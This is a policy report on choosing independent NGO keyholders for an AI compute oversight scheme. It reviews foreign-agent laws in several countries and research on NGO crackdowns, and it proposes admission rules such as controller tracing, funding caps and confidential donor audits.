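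In February 2025 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, gave preliminary approval to a bill with a much higher rate, an 80% tax on donations from foreign states to Israeli NGOs. An NGO would keep $100,000 of a $500,000 donation. Supporters argued that foreign governments shouldn't buy influence over Israeli policy through NGOs. Opponents replied that the tax would fall mainly on human rights and peace groups, since organisations on the right rely more on private donors abroad, whose gifts the bill did not tax. A keyholder scheme that screened only for money from foreign states would also miss private donations from abroad.

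Nicaragua has closed most of its NGOs. Since mass protests in 2018, Daniel Ortega's government has cancelled the registration of more than 5,000 organisations, 1,500 of them on a single day in August 2024. The government usually said they had not filed proper accounts. Many were small religious or social groups with no visible part in politics, so staying out of politics does not guarantee that an NGO will survive. In May 2023 parliament also dissolved the Nicaraguan Red Cross and created a new one under the health ministry. A gatekeeper who recognised the name might think the new organisation had been independent for decades.

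Under a Chinese law in force since January 2017, an overseas NGO must either register an office with the police or file with them any temporary activity it runs with a Chinese partner. To open an office, it also needs an approved state body to agree to supervise it. The government said the law would protect foreign NGOs' lawful interests and guide their work. If an international NGO with a Beijing office held a key, its vote could put the office and its staff at risk, even if the NGO was based in Geneva and took no Chinese money. A gatekeeper would therefore have to check where an NGO works as well as where it is registered.

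### The United States since 2025

Established democracies can pressure NGOs without a new law. On 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Donald Trump signed a memorandum called *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*. It directs counter-terrorism task forces to investigate organisations suspected of supporting political violence, and their funders. The Treasury must trace the money, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must ensure that no tax-exempt organisation finances such violence, even indirectly.

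The Trump administration argues that recent attacks came out of organised campaigns and that people who pay for violence are as responsible as those who commit it. Civil liberties groups reply that paying for violence is already a crime. They also object to the memorandum listing "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the motives behind the violence, because investigators could choose targets by their opinions. Trump had said in August that George Soros, whose Open Society Foundations support rights groups in many countries, should face racketeering charges. The foundations denied funding violence.

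American NGOs have more protection than Georgian ones. A president can't dissolve a domestic non-profit by decree, and federal law bars the president from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. An organisation that loses its tax exemption can challenge the decision in court. But an investigation can frighten donors even if it finds nothing, as with Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office. The United States would almost certainly hold a key, so any American NGOs that also held keys would judge workloads alongside a government that can investigate their funders.

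### Why governments choose laws

Dupuy, Ron and Prakash argued in *Hands Off My Regime!* that governments want foreign aid but fear it when it reaches NGOs that may help the opposition. They tested this explanation with data on the 153 countries from 1993 to 2012. Their method, event history analysis, estimates how the chance of an event, here the passing of a restrictive law, changes with conditions over time. When foreign aid to a country was about 2.7 times as high (one unit on a logarithmic scale), the probability of a new law was 6.7% higher. The link was stronger after competitive elections.

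These are correlations, and donors may send more money to countries whose NGOs were already annoying the government. But the pattern suggests that a government may be especially likely to restrict NGOs after winning a hard-fought election. A keyholder scheme that checked its members on a fixed date every few years could miss that period.

Suparna Chaudhry's *The Assault on Civil Society* (2022) examines why some states use violence against NGOs and others use administrative crackdown, her term for legal barriers to their entry, funding and advocacy. She collected data on both methods in all countries from 1990 to 2013 and compared India with Egypt in more detail. States tend to use violence against immediate threats, such as protests. They are more likely to use laws against slower threats, such as NGOs that influence elections, because violence can damage a government's legitimacy, expose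 officials to prosecution and bring more people onto the streets. An NGO with a key would be a slower threat because it could refuse requests for years, so on Chaudhry's account a hostile government would probably try legal restrictions before violence.

Governments may also hope that voters will accept restrictions aimed only at foreign-funded groups. Kalin tested this between January and June 2026 with about 5,200 people in Türkiye, Hungary and Slovakia. Participants read a short news story about new rules on disclosure, public activities and penalties. Kalin randomly varied whether the rules covered all organisations or only foreign-funded ones, and whether the government justified them on grounds of transparency or national security.

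Singling out foreign-funded groups did not significantly raise support for the rules or make them seem less repressive in any of the three countries. The security argument didn't help either and, if anything, made people more critical. In Türkiye, though, respondents thought the narrower rules were less likely to affect ordinary citizens' freedoms, so people there could see the rules as repressive without expecting to be affected themselves. The experiment used a story about "new regulations", so it can't show how people react to a quiet tax audit, which they may never hear about.

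### Who survived in Ethiopia

The best evidence on what happens to NGOs after such a law comes from Ethiopia. From 2009, an NGO that got more than 10% of its money from abroad could not work on human rights, democracy, gender equality or several other political subjects. The government believed Ethiopians should fund political work in Ethiopia themselves. But local groups that work on contentious issues often can't raise money at home, because people may prefer to give to health, education and poverty relief (*Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression*). A clinic could keep its foreign grants, even above 10%, as long as it stayed out of politics.

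*Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015) found that most local human rights groups disappeared. The survivors either "rebranded" or moved out of the forbidden areas of work. Between 2009 and 2011 the number of registered local NGOs fell 25%, from 2,275 to 1,701, while international NGOs fell only from 266 to 262. A foreign organisation with other countries to work in and a large relief budget could adapt much more easily than a local one.

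Most "briefcase" NGOs, which exist mainly on paper to collect donors' money, also disappeared, which the law's supporters could fairly claim as a success. A gatekeeper using the 2011 register instead of the 2009 one would have met fewer shams, but also far fewer organisations with experience of opposing the state.

EHRCO's *OPEN Report* (2011), by an Ethiopian human rights group that the law affected, says that 127 rights-based NGOs were operating in 2008. That is about 5.6% of the 2,275 local NGOs in 2009. If just over half closed or changed their work, the minimum for "most", about 63 would have remained among 1,701, or 3.7%. If nine in ten did, 13 would have remained, or 0.8%. These percentages are rough because the two counts come from different years and may define NGOs differently.

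Some NGOs adapted to these laws without giving in. The Carnegie Endowment's *Civil Society Under Assault*, which compares Russia, Egypt and Ethiopia, found that groups in all three countries changed their activities and also looked for new sources of money and more resilient ways to organise. Replacing a foreign donor with thousands of small local gifts might make an NGO a better keyholder. An NGO that dropped election monitoring to keep its grant, however, has shown that a government can get it to change its positions, and the government may be able to change its vote as a keyholder too.

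Donors add to the effect. Prakash and Dupuy found in a 2018 study that countries which adopted a restrictive law received about 32% less bilateral aid in later years. Chaudhry and Andrew Heiss's *Are Donors Really Responding?* (2023) covers all countries that received aid from 1981 to 2012, and finds that donors scaled back after anti-NGO laws but didn't leave altogether. They moved money from politically sensitive causes to less sensitive ones. A rights group could therefore lose its foreign grant even where the law still allowed it, because the donor had switched to safer causes such as wells and vaccines.

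Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019. ICNL's *Seven Years On* reports that the new one restored access to foreign funding and let organisations resume work they had stopped. According to ICNL's policy brief, ten of the 11 organisations studied said restored foreign funding was a key help, and nine said registration had become more predictable. The study covered only working organisations, so it left out those that closed in 2010 and never reopened. The government also kept the power to suspend NGOs, and in late 2024 it suspended several rights groups, including EHRCO, for some months.

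### Why an honest gatekeeper gets a biased pool

After a crackdown, the NGOs still on the official register are disproportionately apolitical or close to the state. Critics lose their registration or funding, some of the remaining NGOs stop criticising the government, and the government can register new organisations of its own. Because of this selection effect, the NGOs the gatekeeper most needs may never apply, and even if it judges every applicant fairly, it can still give a seat to an NGO captured by the state.

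A law that removes independent NGOs can greatly raise the chance that a GONGO gets a seat, even if the gatekeeper judges applicants as well as before. Suppose that 30 independent NGOs and ten GONGOs apply for a seat, and that the gatekeeper judges each applicant correctly 80% of the time. It would approve 24 independent NGOs and two GONGOs. If it then drew one approved applicant by lot, the chance of seating a GONGO would be about 8%. If a new law removed 25 of the independent NGOs before they could apply, the gatekeeper would approve four independent NGOs and two GONGOs, and the chance would rise to 33%. To bring it back down to 8% without rejecting more independent NGOs, the gatekeeper would have to spot about 97% of the GONGOs instead of 80%.

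Apolitical NGOs that survive such laws pose a different problem. A charity that runs clinics may be honest and may never have taken orders from an official, but it may also never have had to refuse a government anything, so nobody can tell from its record whether it would. Its clinics may need annual permits, which give the health ministry leverage that would not appear in the charity's accounts. A gatekeeper that preferred uncontroversial applicants would pick many such charities and might take their lack of enemies as a sign of independence.

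Comparing what each applicant did before and after the law would help. An NGO that published reports on police violence until the month a funding limit took effect, and then switched to road safety, should explain why. It may have a good answer, since its staff could have faced prison. That fear deserves sympathy, but it is also a reason to doubt that the NGO could refuse a request from the same government.

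The gatekeeper would also have to look beyond the current register for candidates. Comparing it with a list from the year before the crackdown would show which organisations the law removed, and some of their former staff may still be working abroad or without a legal entity. In Ethiopia, a search in 2011 could have started from the 127 rights-based groups that existed in 2008. If NGOs could nominate individuals, a former director could be a candidate even if the organisation no longer existed.

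## What separates a fair independence test from a law that silences critics?

A keyholder scheme has to ask NGOs who funds them. Foreign-agent laws in countries such as Russia and Georgia require much of the same information, including donors' names, amounts and countries of origin. A gatekeeper can't detect a captured seat without this information, but one that collects it carelessly may reject the NGOs their governments most want to silence, and may also give those governments a list of donors to punish.

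### Two views of foreign money

People who want governments to watch foreign money worry mainly about secrecy. According to Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), the US Justice Department argued in September 2026 that disclosure helps stop foreign governments from using hidden agents, false affiliations and covert funding to influence public debate illegally. Sohn (2026) argued in *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee that American non-profits are tax-exempt in exchange for serving the common good, and that Congress never meant them to act as foreign proxies. Critics of the Trump administration share some of this concern. Weissman (2026) told the same committee that the administration had weakened the agencies that combat foreign influence, and called the Foreign Agents Registration Act the most important tool for monitoring it.

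The argument for treating foreign money with more suspicion than the same amount of domestic money is stronger for a keyholder than for an ordinary NGO. A foreign government that captured a seat would gain a share in a veto over another country's most important computations, for far less than it would cost to build a rival cluster. Foreign funders are also harder to investigate. If a domestic company secretly pays an NGO's director, the police can seize the company's records and question its staff, but a foreign ministry that made the same payment could ignore the police.

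Opponents reply that any rule singling out foreign money will be used against critics. CIVICUS calls foreign-agent laws "instruments of control", whatever governments say about transparency. As in Ethiopia, groups that criticise the state often can't raise money at home, so even a neutrally worded rule falls mainly on them. Careful drafting gives limited protection, because a later government can use the same words against other people. In the 1950s American prosecutors charged the civil rights leader W.E.B. Du Bois under the 1938 act for circulating an anti-nuclear petition at the "request" of a French non-profit, though a judge acquitted him. A democracy's rule may also do its worst damage in other countries. Governments have used the 1938 act's broad language to justify harsher laws in Russia, Nicaragua and Kyrgyzstan, according to ICNL's *Reforming the Foreign Agents Registration Act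 to Protect U.S. Nonprofits* (2026).

The opponents have the better case about laws. Their argument also shows that the gatekeeper for a keyholder seat should not treat foreign money as proof of control, but not that the gatekeeper can do without knowing who the funders are. The scheme has an advantage over a law, because an NGO that dislikes the questions can decline to apply and carry on working as before.

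### Five questions for any rule

International standards on freedom of association help to show what is wrong with foreign-agent laws. The OSCE, a regional security organisation, says that any restriction on this freedom must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and not discriminate. It finds that foreign-agent laws generally fail these tests. The UN's special rapporteurs on freedom of assembly and association, who are independent experts, have also examined such laws. Voule, then the rapporteur, devoted a 2022 report to NGOs' access to money, particularly from abroad, and their right to seek and receive it. The UN Human Rights Committee may soon add more detail in a general comment on freedom of association that it has been preparing. In its *Submission before the Human Rights Committee* (2025), the Robert and Ethel Kennedy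 Human Rights Center asked the committee to address foreign-agent laws in that comment.

These standards protect an NGO's right to exist, raise money and speak. They give nobody a right to a keyholder seat, so a gatekeeper can refuse an applicant on weaker evidence than a court would need to punish it. But the standards suggest five questions that a fair rule should be able to answer:

- Does the rule turn on proven control, or on foreign money alone?
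- Does it treat money from the NGO's own government and from companies in the same way?
- Who decides, and on what evidence?
- Does failing cost only the seat, or also the organisation's legal existence?
- Is there a prompt appeal to someone independent?

Control matters because foreign money by itself is only a possible danger. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe considers that foreign funding of NGOs cannot be questioned* reports that the Venice Commission, in a 2019 report, accepted restrictions on foreign funding only if they aim to avert "a real, and not only hypothetical, danger". Suppose two NGOs each get 60% of their income from abroad. One has 3,000 members in 20 countries, while a single ministry approves the other's yearly plan. A rule based on control rather than foreign money would distinguish between them. But funders who control an NGO seldom put their orders in writing, so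 a gatekeeper that insisted on seeing a written order would admit almost everybody. It would have to accept other evidence, such as who appoints the board and what happened to staff who annoyed the funder.

A test based on "foreign" money is flawed because a British government grant gives Britain the same leverage over an NGO in London, where the money is domestic, as over one in Delhi, where it is foreign. EITI instead requires independence from government and companies. Equal treatment is also a legal concern. ECNL's *International standards on access to foreign funding for CSOs* quotes a Venice Commission warning that states need a specific justification for imposing extra reporting duties on associations but not on businesses. A gatekeeper can also treat funders beyond the reach of the police fairly, by demanding more documents whenever its auditor can't examine a funder, wherever that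 funder is based.

A ministry should not decide whether its own critics are independent. Whoever does decide should rely on specific allegations that the NGO can answer. The burden of proof can depend on what the NGO stands to lose. A state should have to prove its case before it fines or closes an NGO. An applicant for a keyholder seat can reasonably have to show who controls it, because it has the contracts and the minutes, but it should not have to prove that no foreigner has ever influenced its opinions, because nobody could prove that.

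An NGO that fails the test should lose only its chance of the seat. This is hard to guarantee, because the NGO's home government could cite a published finding of dependence on a foreign donor when prosecuting it. The gatekeeper could reduce this risk by publishing only the names of the NGOs it admits and sending its reasons privately to those it refuses, who could publish them if they wished. But a pattern of biased refusals would then stay hidden unless enough rejected applicants came forward.

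An appeal must also be quick enough to be useful. The Court of Justice took about 28 months to decide the case against Hungary's 2017 label. An NGO waiting that long for a ruling to restore its seat would miss nine quarterly votes on chip rules.

### The United States

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) covers people in the United States who work for a "foreign principal" in politics, public relations or fundraising, or in dealings with officials. They must register with the Justice Department, report every six months and label the material they distribute. Under the text in the department's *FARA Index and Act*, a foreign principal can be a government or any other organisation based abroad, such as a French charity.

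The American act defines an agent more broadly than its usual summary suggests. A person becomes an agent by acting on a foreign principal's orders, under its control or direction, or simply at its request. The same applies if the orders or requests come from an intermediary that a foreign principal controls, or that gets all or a "major part" of its money from one. ICNL warns that an NGO with enough foreign funding could count as an agent itself. But as the act is worded, the financing test applies to the intermediary, and the agent must still act at somebody's order, request or direction. That is a higher bar than Russia's law sets, though lower than the European Court of Human Rights suggested. The court told Russia that the American act requires direction or control, but a request can be enough.

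A request can also be trivial. In 2019 the Justice Department advised an American religious organisation to register because it had helped foreign visitors prepare banners for an anti-abortion march. In 2020 it gave the same advice to an environmental group that had a foreign government's grant to improve how multinational companies buy products from tropical countries. According to ICNL's guide (updated September 2026), the act defines neither "request" nor "major part", and an NGO that claims an exemption must prove that it qualifies. ICNL, which collected these opinions, wants Congress to limit the act to agents of foreign governments and parties.

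Some FARA exemptions suit businesses better than NGOs. *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* explains that an agent registered under the ordinary lobbying law need not register under FARA if the work is not for a foreign government or political party and does not mainly benefit one. A foreign carmaker's lobbyist can use this exemption, but an NGO that campaigns among the public instead of lobbying officials probably can't. The gap may widen, because in August 2026 the Justice Department said it was considering a final rule that would expand the exemptions corporations and law firms commonly use, though it gave no date (Covington, *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations*, 2026).

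FARA enforcement has changed direction while the definition of an agent has stayed the same. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, by Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues, describes how Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges in early 2025 to cases that resembled traditional espionage. That September, in a memorandum on political violence, Trump told the FBI's counter-terrorism task forces to investigate possible FARA violations as well. Lawyers disagree about what has happened since. Wiley called criminal enforcement "relatively quiet" in September 2026, while *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, by Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, describes an increasingly aggressive approach.

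Politicians have used the act against non-profits without waiting for prosecutors. In 2026 more than a dozen state attorneys general claimed in a letter that over 150 American non-profits should register because they had received money from private foreign donors. The FRONT Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would go further by adding non-profits that receive foreign money to the definition of a foreign principal (Inside Political Law's *Congress Weighs Foreign Agent Disclosure and Registration Bills* (2025)). An American who acted at such a non-profit's request might then have to register as its foreign agent.

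The act still differs from Russia's in two ways that protect NGOs. Registration doesn't bar an organisation from any activity, and officials can't put an NGO on the register by their own order. If an NGO refuses to register, the Justice Department has to seek an injunction or a conviction in court. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect on 1 July 2025 and applies to charities and NGOs as well as lobbyists. It requires disclosure but bans no activity, according to DLA Piper's *Westminster Watch* (2026). Anyone who does political influence work at the direction of a foreign power must register it within 28 days. An "enhanced tier" for Russia and Iran covers more activities. *UK Launches Foreign Influence Register as Critics Question China Exemption* puts the maximum penalty at two years in prison,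 or five for the countries the government considers most dangerous. It also reports criticism that China is not among those countries.

The scheme requires registration only when a foreign government directs an NGO, so an NGO can accept its grant without registering as long as nobody tells it what to do in return. That protects NGOs from a label they don't deserve, but the same test would miss much of the influence a keyholder scheme needs to detect. For example, it would miss an NGO that shelves a report for fear of losing its grant, because nobody told it to do so.

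The scheme has also drawn criticism for having few entries. Its public register had 11 on 5 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, which reproduces ministers' answers to members of parliament. NGO Monitor's *Britain's charity sector has a blind spot when it comes to extremism* counted 12 that month and called this "plainly inadequate". NGO Monitor campaigns against many human rights groups, but its complaint is hard to dismiss or confirm, because a short register could mean either that few people take direction from foreign powers or that most who do have not registered. The register also leaves out most enhanced-tier entries, because the government publishes only those that concern political influence. The first annual report, which should include the number of registrations in each tier, was due as soon as practicable after 30 June 2026,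 but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

### The European Union

In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive on lobbying done on behalf of governments outside the EU. Organisations that do this work would have to register in the EU country where they are based and disclose which government they work for, which policies they want to influence and roughly how much they earn, according to a summary in BILL's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation*. The directive is not yet law. Parliament adopted its position in November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions. The member states agreed theirs on 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026)), so the two can now negotiate a final text.

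The proposed directive's first article reflects the EU's experience with Hungary. It seeks transparency without creating "a climate of distrust" that might deter people from funding the organisations (EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)637*). The Court of Justice had found similar mistrust in the Hungarian label. The directive would cover work done on behalf of a foreign government and is meant to exclude ordinary foreign grants.

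The European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025) sets out several safeguards in Parliament's version. Independent national authorities would supervise the registers and warn an organisation before punishing it. Parliament would also treat a private body as an arm of a foreign government if that government has "decisive influence or ultimate control" over it. A gatekeeper could use this test to find state money that reaches an NGO through a private foundation.

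The member states' version removes the limits on penalties and lets countries add their own transparency measures, provided these don't arbitrarily restrict particular organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026). A government like Orbán's would surely claim that its measures met that condition, and NGOs might again have to wait years for a court to rule against them.

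NGOs object to Parliament's text as well. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without Stigmatisation* warns that vague definitions leave room for misuse when countries write the directive into national law. Its particular concern is Turkey and the Western Balkans, where governments could present the directive as European approval for their own foreign-agent laws.

### How the rules compare

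The table applies the five questions to these three sets of rules and to two of the laws from Russia and Hungary.

| | Control or foreign money? | Domestic money treated alike? | Who decides, on what evidence? | Cost of failing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US act (1938) | Order, request, direction or control; terms vague | No | Justice Department, then courts; NGO must prove an exemption | Registration and reports; prison for wilful breach | Court decides before any penalty |
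| UK scheme (2025) | Direction by a foreign power | No | Organisations register themselves; Home Office oversees | Disclosure; prison for breach | Courts try offences |
| EU directive (proposed) | Work on behalf of a foreign government | No | National authorities, independent in Parliament's version | Disclosure; penalties unsettled | Parliament wants an effective remedy; no known deadline |
| Russia (2022) | Neither needed; "influence" is enough | No | Justice Ministry, by its own order | Loss of many rights; prosecution or closure | Only after listing, in Russian courts |
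| Hungary (2017) | Foreign money above a fixed sum | No | Court register, from the NGO's own reports | Public label and reports | EU ruling three years after the law began |

The British scheme does best on control and the Russian law does worst on almost everything, but none of the five covers money from an NGO's own government. If an American NGO were funded entirely by grants from the US government and an American AI developer, it would appear on none of these registers, even though it could be the least independent applicant for a seat. Registration also doesn't prove dependence, as the religious group with the banners shows. A gatekeeper could treat an entry in the American or British register as a reason to ask about the relationship it describes, but the gatekeeper would still need its own test of independence.

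### When disclosure endangers donors

Some donors have good reason to stay anonymous. A Russian who gives money to an organisation that Russia has declared "undesirable" risks prosecution, and a Nicaraguan business that funds a critic of Ortega may face a tax inspection. If the scheme required NGOs to publish every donor's name, those with donors in repressive countries would have to expose those donors or stay out of the scheme, and many might stay out. A 2025 report by Gina Romero, who succeeded Voule as special rapporteur, found that organisations were already lowering their profile and avoiding public advocacy to escape surveillance and reprisals (Statewatch's *UN report warns of existential threat to civil liberties*).

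Existing transparency rules take this danger into account. Britain can withhold an entry to protect a person or organisation, and registrants can use its guidance, *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), to learn how to provide evidence that information should stay private. The European Parliament would let authorities limit publication where it might expose someone to a violation of their fundamental rights.

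A keyholder scheme could go further and have NGOs disclose their donors in confidence. Each applicant would give an outside auditor a full list of its donors and supporting bank records. The auditor would check who the large donors were, whether they had links to a keyholder or an AI developer, and what they had asked for in return. The panel would then receive a version without names. It might learn that donor A, a private foundation with no shares in AI companies, provides 22% of the income and appoints nobody to the board. Only the auditor should see the names, because governments and companies would choose two of the five members on the panel suggested earlier. A donor hiding from one of those governments would hardly be safe if that government's nominee could read the list.

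Small donors need even less scrutiny. If the auditor investigated only donors who provide 5% or more of an NGO's income, there would be at most 20 to investigate. People who give $50 each have little individual influence over the NGO, and they may be in the most danger if someone leaks the list. But a government could get around the threshold by sending 40% of the budget through nine friends, each giving about 4.4%, so the auditor would still have to look for signs of a common source, such as payments that arrive together or from linked accounts.

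Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking an NGO's donors. ICIJ's reporters identified the 59 Chinese GONGOs from public records, and nobody could repeat that work on donors whose names only an auditor had seen. The public would have to trust the auditor, who might be careless or take a bribe. An NGO with something to hide would want the same protection, so the gatekeeper should grant it donor by donor, on evidence of a real risk, and require the NGO to name its other donors publicly.

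The auditor's files would be valuable to the governments the donors fear. Hackers could steal them, and a court in the auditor's country could order the auditor to hand them over, much as OpenAI subpoenaed documents from its critics. Destroying the donors' names once the panel has decided would limit the damage, but then nobody could check the decision on appeal or notice two years later that a donor had acquired shares in an AI company. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the names until the deadline for appeals and ask for a new list at each review, though this means more work for small NGOs.

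A few donors can't safely be named even to an auditor. If one of them provides a third of an NGO's income, the gatekeeper can't tell whether that donor is a frightened dissident or a foreign intelligence service. It should refuse the seat, even though it may be rejecting an independent organisation. The NGO could still keep both its donor and its work, which Russia's law wouldn't allow.

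## What set of rules would be hardest to game?

A single admission test is easy to get around. A ministry can properly register its own NGO, a government can hide its funding by sending it through friendly donors, and officials can disqualify a critic by putting it on a list. Several rules together are harder to game because an applicant that passes one may fail another. The six rules below are original to this report and untested. They rely on an independent panel to make the decisions and an outside auditor to check confidential evidence for it.

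| Rule | Attack it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace money and leaders to whoever ultimately controls them | Front groups, disguised state money, officials with second jobs | Misses cash, spoken orders and fear |
| 2. Cap income from any one controller at 25%, and from keyholders, AI developers, chipmakers and their large shareholders at 10% in total | Funding dependence | Donors can split gifts; a government can scare other donors away |
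| 3. Allow no more than two NGO seats tied to one funder or one state | Flooding by front groups; conflicts of interest that several NGOs share | The funder limit fails if tracing misses the link |
| 4. Give official labels no automatic weight | Foreign-agent lists; quick registration of friendly groups | More work for the panel |
| 5. Let exiled, dissolved and banned groups apply | Governments that remove critics from the register | A government can stage a ban on its own front group |
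| 6. Review every NGO keyholder yearly and remove it only for listed causes | Capture after admission | Opponents can harass a keyholder with complaints |

### Finding the ultimate controller

The first rule matters most, because the limits on funding and seats depend on it. The auditor traces each large payment back to whoever decided to make it. The panel asks who appoints the board and senior staff, what other posts those people hold, and who could dismiss them. If a ministry has to approve the director, it counts as a controller even if it pays nothing.

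The World Health Organization applies a similar test in its *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016). WHO treats an NGO as a private-sector body if companies influence it strongly enough, through money, a role in its decisions or other means. It also treats a company's philanthropic arm as part of the private sector. By the same reasoning, a grant from the OpenAI Foundation would count as OpenAI's money under the 10% cap.

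WHO's definition of a body "at arm's length" from a company also refers to whether others could reasonably perceive influence. That criterion would be risky for a keyholder scheme, because a hostile government could create that perception with a few newspaper articles. The panel should require evidence of actual influence.

A test with no numbers also leaves a lot to the judgment of the people applying it. Baby Milk Action's *WHO’s Plan to Jointly Work With Privately-Funded Groups Threatens Its Credibility* reports that most of the groups seeking to renew their official status at one WHO board meeting took money from the pharmaceutical, food or alcohol industries. Baby Milk Action is a campaign group, and WHO's rules permit some company money, so this doesn't prove that companies controlled any of the groups. But a fixed cap would have made it easier to tell which groups had taken too much.

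### Capping and measuring funding

The 25% cap works best alongside a reserve. An NGO that gets 25% of its income from its largest funder, and has savings equal to three months' spending, could lose that funder and carry on unchanged for a year.

The European Medicines Agency limits industry funding of the patient, consumer and professional groups it consults (EMA 2018). If medical companies provide more than 20% of a group's income, the money must come from at least three of them, and no company may provide more than half of the group's income. A group could still take 49% from one company and 1% each from two others. A complete ban might have left the agency with few groups to consult. EMA's *Sponsoring of Patients’ Organisations by pharmaceutical industry* reproduces a 2010 news article saying that two thirds of the agency's patient and consumer groups had some industry funding. A keyholder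 scheme needs only a handful of NGOs, so it can be stricter.

The EMA's definition of industry money is worth copying. It includes payments from consultants and public relations firms that work for the industry. A group that manages its own investments must also either confirm that those investments exclude drug companies or count the returns as industry money. Under the same rule, an AI-safety NGO whose endowment held shares in an AI developer would have to count the returns towards its 10%.

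Whether an NGO meets a cap depends only on its largest funder. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration, includes all of them. It is the sum of the squared funding shares, so it equals 1 for an NGO with a single funder and approaches 0 for one with thousands of equal donors. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

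| | Shares of income | Working | Index | Equivalent equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget A | 60%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Budget B, as reported | 20% from each of five funders | 5 × 0.04 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Budget B, after tracing | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.36 + 2 × 0.04 | 0.44 | 2.3 |

Budget B is half as concentrated as budget A when its five funders are counted separately, but more concentrated than A if the auditor finds that one billionaire controls three of them. *Decentralized Society* (Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin, 2022), a paper on identity and voting in online communities, describes the same problem with firms that look independent but may share major shareholders, have directors who are friends or answer to the same government.

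Membership fees can distort the index in the other direction. In EMA's sample budget of €8,650, membership fees provide 46%, three companies provide 37%, and an EU project and bank interest provide the rest. If the fees count as one source, the index is 0.28. If they come from 400 members paying €10 each, and each member counts separately, it is about 0.07. The group would pass EMA's test either way, but it would fail the 10% cap if the three companies were AI developers.

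The 25% cap already keeps the index at or below 0.25, so a separate ceiling at that level would add nothing. Each squared share is at most that share times the largest share, and the shares add up to 1, so the index can never exceed the largest share. The index is more useful as a warning. If it jumps after tracing, as in budget B, the panel should find out why the NGO's funders looked more varied than they were.

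A hostile government could push an NGO over the cap by frightening away its donors. If five donors each provide 20% of its income and three leave, the other two now provide 50% each, and the NGO is over the cap without having done anything wrong. The rule would need a grace period, perhaps a year, for a keyholder that can show it lost donors under pressure. During that time the NGO would depend on the two remaining donors, so the panel would have to watch it more closely.

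### Limiting linked seats

Under the third rule, a seat is tied to any funder that provides at least 10% of the NGO's income, and to any state where the NGO has most of its staff or property. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, has a similar limit. It fills its nominating committee by lottery but allows no more than two members with the same main affiliation.

If one company employs 40% of a large pool of volunteers, its employees would have about a 17% chance of getting six or more places in an unrestricted draw of ten members. With the limit, they could get at most two.

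A keyholder scheme could also use NomCom's lottery method to choose among the NGOs its panel approves, so that governments and companies couldn't press for the friendliest one. BTW Media's *The NomCom lottery and the insider pool* explains that the committee's chair publishes the pool and the method in advance, then draws ten voting members using random data that nobody knew beforehand. Anyone can repeat the draw, and there is time to challenge the result before the committee starts work. The panel would still have to vet applicants first, because a fair draw from a pool of unsuitable NGOs would pick an unsuitable one.

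The limit could leave too few candidates if one foundation funds most of the NGOs that understand AI. The scheme would then have to leave a seat empty or pay for training at NGOs with other funders. Raising the limit to three would defeat its purpose, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Labels, exiles and removal

Under the fourth rule, a foreign-agent label doesn't count against an applicant, and charity status or UN consultative status doesn't count in its favour. The panel can still read an official's reasons for a decision and check any specific allegation. This takes more time than looking up the applicant in a register, and a panel in a hurry might miss a true warning.

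The fifth rule lets an organisation apply without a current registration if it can show what work it has done and who runs it now. If no organisation survives, a former leader can apply as an individual. A government could abuse this rule by banning its own front group so that the group looks like dissidents in exile. A ban should therefore not count in an applicant's favour, and exiles should go through the same tracing as everyone else.

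Admission checks also go out of date. EMA has its groups declare every year that they still qualify, and it fully checks a random selection of up to 20% of them. With five NGO keyholders, that would mean at most one full check a year, and a captured NGO could go several years without one. Five is few enough that the panel should fully check them all every year. It should also hold an extra review when a keyholder changes its director or main funder, or when its home country passes a new law on NGOs.

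Keyholders should be removable only for hiding a controller, exceeding a cap after the grace period, leaking confidential information, letting someone else use the key, or repeatedly failing to respond. They should never be removable for how they vote. Otherwise, the governments and companies that wanted a run would have a reason to complain about every refusal.

### Four invented applicants

A simple admission test might require only that an NGO be in good legal standing at home and get less than half its money from any one source. For each of four invented applicants, this test gives the opposite result from the six rules.

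| Applicant | Simple test | Six rules | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked research society | Admit | Reject | A ministry approves its board |
| Exiled group with a foreign-agent label | Reject | Admit | No controller, and no funder above 25% |
| Safety non-profit | Admit | Reject | 70% of income from shareholders in one AI developer |
| Large membership association | Admit | Reject | Employers in the AI industry pay 42% of its income |

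The research society works in a country whose government holds a key. According to its audited accounts, it gets 92% of its income from members and conferences and only 8% from a ministry. But its secretary-general also has a post in the ruling party, and the ministry approves candidates for its board. The society therefore fails the first rule, though no funding cap would have excluded it. Even if the auditor missed both facts, the limit of two seats per state would prevent the government from filling every NGO seat with similar societies.

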